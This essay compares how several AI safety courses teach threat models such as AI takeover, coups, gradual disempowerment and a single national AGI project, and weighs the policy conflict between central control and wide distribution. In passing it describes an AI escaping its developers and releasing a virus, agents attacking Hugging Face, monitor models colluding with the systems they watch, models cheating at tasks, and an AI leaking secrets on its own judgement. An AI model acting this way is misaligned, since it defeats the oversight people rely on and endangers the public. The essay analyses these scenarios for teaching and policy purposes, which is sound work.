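Threat models can relate to one another in three ways. One catastrophe can cause another, as when a race pushes a company to release a misaligned system. Threats also compete for attention, because a course that spends an evening on coups has less time for scheming AI. And the policies for addressing them can conflict, if a measure that makes an AI takeover less likely makes a coup more likely.

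Most courses treated the newer topics as complements to takeover when they explained causes. How much these topics competed with takeover for attention varied by course, and one new beginner course taught takeover almost exclusively. The conflict over policy is the hardest to resolve, and a specialist course covered it most.

### How one catastrophe leads to another

Jones's 2024 text, which BlueDot Impact assigned in several courses, connects unintended loss of control with takeover. People could lose control without any AI intending it, but AI systems that did intend it could speed up the loss. A takeover could therefore be the last stage of a catastrophe that began with companies cutting the cost of oversight.

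Jones also connects sudden loss of control to concentrated power. He says that if an AI improved itself very quickly but its developers kept control of it, whoever was in charge would gain "a huge amount of power which could be abused". The same jump in capability could therefore lead to a takeover if alignment failed or a coup if it succeeded. But Jones makes this point in one sentence, outside his section on authoritarianism, so a newcomer could easily miss it.

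MIT's course starts with misalignment. Its week on threat models opens with orthogonality and instrumental convergence and covers structural risks only later. By the end of that week, students should be able to explain the two opening ideas and connect the alignment failures from the previous two weeks to large-scale harm. Neither objective requires them to explain how things could go badly with aligned AI. MAIA's summer 2026 curriculum kept the same order, with outer and inner alignment before threat models.

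This order makes misalignment look like the root cause of every catastrophe on the list. That is true of Davidson's version of gradual disempowerment, in which the AI systems are slightly misaligned, but not of a coup by a president whose robots obey him perfectly. A student who has just learned why an AI might seek power could easily assume that gradual disempowerment means an AI seeking power slowly. A teaching assistant could correct this in a couple of minutes if it came up.

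BlueDot Impact also included material on AI takeover in its lessons on the other threats. For the power concentration option, which covered humans seizing power, it assigned the video about AI 2027, a story best known for its AI takeover. It listed "The AI takeover we won't see coming" among the optional readings on gradual disempowerment.

In its technical course, BlueDot Impact listed coups, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and infrastructure collapse side by side as harms to defend against. A list like this helps with planning defences, but it can hide connections between the harms. For example, an attack on the power grid might give a president an excuse to claim emergency powers, and a pandemic might persuade a government to put AI in charge of more decisions than it had planned.

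### Choosing which threats to study

BlueDot Impact promises that participants will leave its AGI Strategy course "with an opinion on which threats matter". In spring 2026 its shared readings included one on takeover, but it offered no option on takeover after the lesson on prioritising threats.

Takeover had no option of its own, probably because BlueDot considered it essential, though it may have considered takeover less important than the four threats that did have options. Everybody read about takeover, and much of the next unit dealt with containing dangerous systems. If BlueDot did consider it essential, the options competed mainly with one another. Someone who chose gradual disempowerment had less time for the economic side of power concentration, which is a pity, because both begin with people losing their bargaining power.

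The choice also combined the question of which threat is worst with the question of which threat a particular person can do something about. BlueDot says participants will work out "which problems matter most and which path fits your skills". Collins found many of the threats compelling but pursued the one that suited his background. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, because the field covers more if economists study wages and virologists study pandemics than if everyone picks the same worst threat. But an option's popularity would then be weak evidence of which catastrophe participants thought most likely.

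In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praised the course for treating AGI as a strategic issue as well as a technical one, and called incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity "the real drivers". That is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by a structural perspective. This is only one person's account, but it shows that somebody could finish the course thinking more about institutions than about any single threat.

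The September 2026 version no longer had the four options. BlueDot Impact ended the unit on threats with a lesson called "Bring the arguments together". The title suggests that BlueDot now wanted everyone to see how the threats fit together. Participants still had to form a judgement, but later in the course, in a lesson called "Your assessment of the situation" at the end of the fourth unit, after the lessons on strategy and objections.

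The lesson on the Hugging Face incident is harder to interpret. The July attack by OpenAI's agents is an obvious case study for loss of control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) that it had increased his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines. He was most scared by how the machines communicated and how selflessly they behaved. BlueDot, however, put its lesson in the unit on the race to AGI, directly after the one on competition and coordination. The lesson's title and position suggest that BlueDot used the incident at least partly to discuss how companies and governments should respond.

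### A beginner course focused on takeover

Lens Academy, a small non-profit founded by the engineer Luc Brinkman, instead focused its beginner course on takeover. It tested its first course on 20 students over seven weeks and planned a larger trial for April 2026. It then launched Superintelligence 101, a six-week course for beginners, and said the name would probably change. By August it was advertising AI Risk Fundamentals, apparently the same course. *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* describes AI Risk Fundamentals as a "beginner course focused on takeover x-risk" (existential risk).

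The main text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the book's central scenario, an AI called Sable copies itself out of its developer's control. It releases a virus so that humans desperate for a cure will give it computing power and access to the physical world. It uses these to become more intelligent and eventually makes Earth uninhabitable for humans.

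Lens advertised the June round in *Learn about the risks of superintelligence*, with about five hours of study a week and the following topics:

- why many researchers think advanced AI could pose an existential risk
- the main arguments about alignment and control
- intelligence explosions and feedback loops
- governance and how society might respond
- ways to contribute to AI safety

Power concentration and gradual disempowerment aren't on the list, although a group could discuss them under governance. Lens's course takes 30 hours, slightly longer than AGI Strategy, so a shortage of time relative to that course doesn't explain why Lens left them out.

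Brinkman gives the reason in *Co-found Lens Academy with me*. He wants to teach the part of AI safety "most likely to cause human extinction" in a way that people remember, rather than survey every possible risk. He also tells potential co-founders that Lens probably isn't right for them if they have already decided to work on biosecurity, power concentration or gradual disempowerment. This means that covering those risks at Lens would take time from what he considers the main problem, not that he considers them unreal.

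*We started Lens Academy* also argues that most introductions touch on many topics, so people finish them unable to explain why alignment is hard or to think strategically about what to work on. Lens therefore asks students to explain ideas in their own words, and an AI tutor responds to what they write.

In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant who had at first worried that a single book would be restrictive says it gave the weekly discussions a clear structure. Before looking back at each chapter, participants wrote down what they remembered, and then what they doubted or found confusing. BlueDot could use the same exercises to teach the coups report. This praise is therefore partly for the teaching method, and doesn't show that beginners should study takeover in particular.

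### Central control or wide distribution

The experts whom BlueDot Impact interviewed for its 2025 redesign disagreed over policy. Some favoured central control of AI because they feared bad actors, while others wanted to spread it more widely because they feared concentrated power. If a terrorist group could use a powerful model to make a virus, it seems reasonable to let only a few trusted people have the model. But those people might seize power, which seems a good reason to let many others have it too.

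In July 2026, Barak described the same conflict on the blog Windows on Theory as "control vs. distribution", and warned that a measure against one bad scenario could make another worse. Restricting access to the best models or keeping AI research secret gives governments and companies more control, while open access and more transparency distribute power. Barak thinks neither extreme would work. He is especially worried about concentrated power, so he wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

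Fear of takeover can support either limiting AI development to a few developers or spreading it among many. With fewer developers, there are fewer chances for somebody to build a misaligned system and less pressure to rush, but with more, no single AI is so far ahead that nothing can resist it. Fear of concentrated power can also support either policy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing democracies from turning autocratic and ensuring that autocracies don't dominate the world after AGI. Somebody worried mainly about foreign autocracies might want a strong national AI project, while somebody worried mainly about autocracy at home might oppose it.

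BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course introduced beginners to this dispute. Its first-unit readings included "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" and a piece about stability in the competition for AI advantage. The participant who wrote *a playbook for securing ai* learned from Ngo's text to associate small actors with the dangers of decentralised AI and large actors with those of centralised AI. Sorting threats this way is useful because it shows which ones a policy might make worse.

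BlueDot Impact's governance course seems to have gone further. Its unit on proposals listed lessons called "Visions of Victory", "Face off" and "Argue it out (with yourself)". If the lessons match their titles, participants had to compare whole plans and argue against their own.

Lens also has a policy in mind. *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* predicts that the book will convince enough people to bring about a global pause in developing superintelligence. Somebody would have to enforce the pause, probably by monitoring the world's most powerful computers. Someone worried about coups would want to know who did the monitoring and who could stop them from abusing it, questions that a beginner who had studied only takeover might not think to ask.

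### One AGI project

The conflict is easiest to see in a proposal for the US government to replace the country's competing AI companies with a single AGI project under its direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how this might happen without formally nationalising the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make companies accept national defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials. If the project took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train a leading model.

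This is attractive to someone worried about terrorism, because there would be one set of models to guard and one organisation deciding who could use them. But a thief would need to break into only one place.

For someone worried about competition, the project would be like a merger between Ashdown and Birch, the two freight firms, because neither would need to drop its reviewers to keep up with the other. But the project would still have foreign rivals, and they might see it as a bid for military dominance and speed up. An international project could end that race too, if every leading country joined and none kept a secret programme.

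For someone worried about takeover, the project's main advantage is time. Its managers could delay a release for six months without losing customers, and safety researchers from every company could work together. But the researchers might all make the same mistake, with no rival team to notice it. If the project's AI turned against them, no other AI would be strong enough to help.

The project looks worst to someone worried about coups. A few people would have exclusive access to the strongest AI, and they would answer to the president. A hidden loyalty could spread to every system the government bought. An international project might be safer in this respect, because several governments would have to agree on important decisions. But if one group captured it, no comparable power would be left outside to resist.

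Gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the project. Ministries and companies would still have reasons to replace people with AI, which would now come from the project. The government could slow this down by limiting what it released, but it would also own a source of income and labour that didn't depend on its citizens, which is what worries Drago and Laine.

An invented example shows why two sensible people might disagree about the project. Ana thinks each AI developer has a 5% chance of losing control of its system, while Ben thinks the chance is 1%. Both put the chance of a coup at 2% if five companies compete and 12% if there is a single project. They treat all these chances as independent.

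| Chance of losing control or a coup (invented) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Five competing companies | 24% | 7% |
| One project | 16% | 13% |
| One project, with safeguards that cut the chance of a coup to 4% | 9% | 5% |

Ana's first figure is high because any of the five companies could lose control, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. She therefore supports the project, and Ben opposes it, although they agree completely about coups. They would both support it if the safeguards were strong enough.

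But the assumption of independence matters a great deal. If all five companies used similar methods, they might share the same flaw, so that either all of them lost control or none did. Five companies would then be hardly more dangerous than one. Ana's 24% would fall to about 7%, and she would prefer competition even to the project with safeguards. The choice therefore depends partly on how similar the companies' failures would be. A course could usefully ask participants to consider this technical question.

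### Audits, transparency and AI that refuses

Some measures would help whichever threat proved most serious. BlueDot's 2025 plan included model audits and tests for dangerous capabilities in its second layer of defence. Audits for hidden aims are useful against both coups and takeovers. In a single project, the auditors would need to report to someone other than the people running it, such as a legislature or another country.

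Transparency can help too, depending on what people publish. Instructions for training a dangerous model would help terrorists as well as watchdogs, but a public record of which decisions a ministry gives to AI would help voters and be of little use to terrorists. Such a record might also help against gradual disempowerment, which audits of individual systems could miss because each system may be doing what its owner asked.

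Barak wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own, because the executive branch has adopted it faster than the bodies meant to restrain it. He also suggests using AI as a monitor. Officials could let it read far more classified material than they would show a human inspector and then erase its memory, and they couldn't hide wrongdoing from the AI in a mass of documents.

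This proposal depends on Barak's view that current models show "bounded misalignment". They may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but they don't secretly work together towards a goal of their own, so one model can monitor another. He accepts that more capable models might start to scheme. The monitors could then help the systems they were meant to watch, and society would also lose one of its main protections against a coup. This is a good practical reason to teach the two threats together.

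Another possible protection is to build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Barak shares the aim but thinks relying on a model's character would fail. He argues that a model working inside a classified system would have too little information about the outside world to recognise a plot. He also doesn't want models to have the autonomy they would need to stop one, for example by acting as an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement.

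People worried about takeover have a similar objection, because an AI that can overrule its operators for good reasons can also do it for bad ones. But refusing an order is much less dangerous than leaking documents or fighting back. An AI that stopped working when asked to fire on a parliament would protect against a coup without taking power itself. Forethought's proposal that AI should obey the law is closer to this kind of refusal than to whistleblowing.

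BlueDot handled such disagreements by saying that people should debate how thick each layer of defence should be, not whether to have it. This approach works for most audits but less well for a single national project, because a country can't both merge its AI companies and keep them competing.

### What should beginners learn first?

#### Takeover first

Lens makes the best case for starting with takeover. If misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, people need to understand it well, and one reading among many probably won't be enough. Takeover is also a natural place to start because the gradual disempowerment paper and the coups report both cover what could go wrong even if AI does as it is told, which makes much more sense to someone who already knows why AI might disobey.

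The order may matter because people don't always come back to the basics. If a beginner never studies the main argument again, the first course has to teach it properly. In a comment, Brinkman said it was hard to get even experienced people to think about the core of the problem. He gave the example of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which had tried to run a strategy curriculum, but the fellows apparently preferred to get on with the research they had come to do.

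However, there isn't much evidence that Lens's choice of text works better. *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* cites a trial book club and several people who mentioned the book when they applied to another programme. It also accepts that the book doesn't explain its arguments and evidence in depth, and that AI safety insiders who read it weren't persuaded that alignment is as hard as its authors believe. Lens thinks this is because the book relies on parables meant for the public, but it could also be because insiders know more of the counterarguments. Barak, for example, finds AI 2027 much more realistic than the book's story about Sable, because AI 2027 relies less on a sudden jump in capability.

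One commenter had taken BlueDot's technical curriculum in both 2023 and 2024 and still felt the book had clarified important intuitions about how superintelligence might develop. This gives some support to Lens's complaint about broad introductions, although those BlueDot courses were mostly about alignment and wouldn't count as broad by 2026 standards.

#### More attention for other catastrophes

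Others think that focusing on takeover leaves too little attention for catastrophes that are at least as likely. An older essay, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimated about a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI, half of it from scenarios other than loss of control, and argued that Open Philanthropy should therefore look beyond misaligned, power-seeking AI. By the same reasoning, a course that spent nearly all its time on takeover would neglect half the risk.

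The figures are rough judgements, though, and the other half covers several catastrophes. Loss of control could still be the most likely single catastrophe, which would be a reason to give it the most teaching time, but not all of it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason that doesn't depend on such estimates. Aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid AI progress creates, but "not all of them." Some would arrive before superintelligence did. Others, such as how to share power after AGI, need an agreement before anyone has a decisive advantage. If so, a society can't deal with takeover first and leave everything else until later, and the same logic can reasonably be applied to a syllabus.

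This argument is stronger for coups than for gradual disempowerment, at least if Davidson is right that people would have years to respond to gradual disempowerment. It also concerns what society should prepare for, so a beginner could still spend the first three weeks on takeover and the next three on everything else without putting anyone in danger.

#### A broad survey

The Center for AI Safety favors a broad approach in both its course and its textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. It says that understanding the risks takes "knowledge from a variety of disciplines, not just machine learning", including engineering and economics. A broad course can therefore show an economist, for instance, that economics is useful in the field.

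Studying several possible catastrophes also leaves students better prepared if the person who designed their course is wrong about which is most likely. Barak tried to get a similar breadth of views through his choice of speakers at Harvard. In the discussion of *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he said he didn't want the course to give only the perspective of OpenAI, where he also works, but admitted that it was easier for him to find speakers there.

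Barak gives another reason for breadth in his 2026 essay. He guesses that if AGI goes badly, it will be because many problems combine in what he calls a "hot mess", rather than because of one event or cause. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and students would find it hard to understand if they had studied only one danger or each danger separately.

But a survey can list many dangers without explaining how any of them works, which is Lens's complaint. Jones's reviews of BlueDot's 2024 courses offer some support for it, since participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. A course could avoid some of this by following one case, such as the single AGI project, through several threat models. Students would still need to understand takeover well to do the exercise, but they would also learn what they might give up to prevent it.
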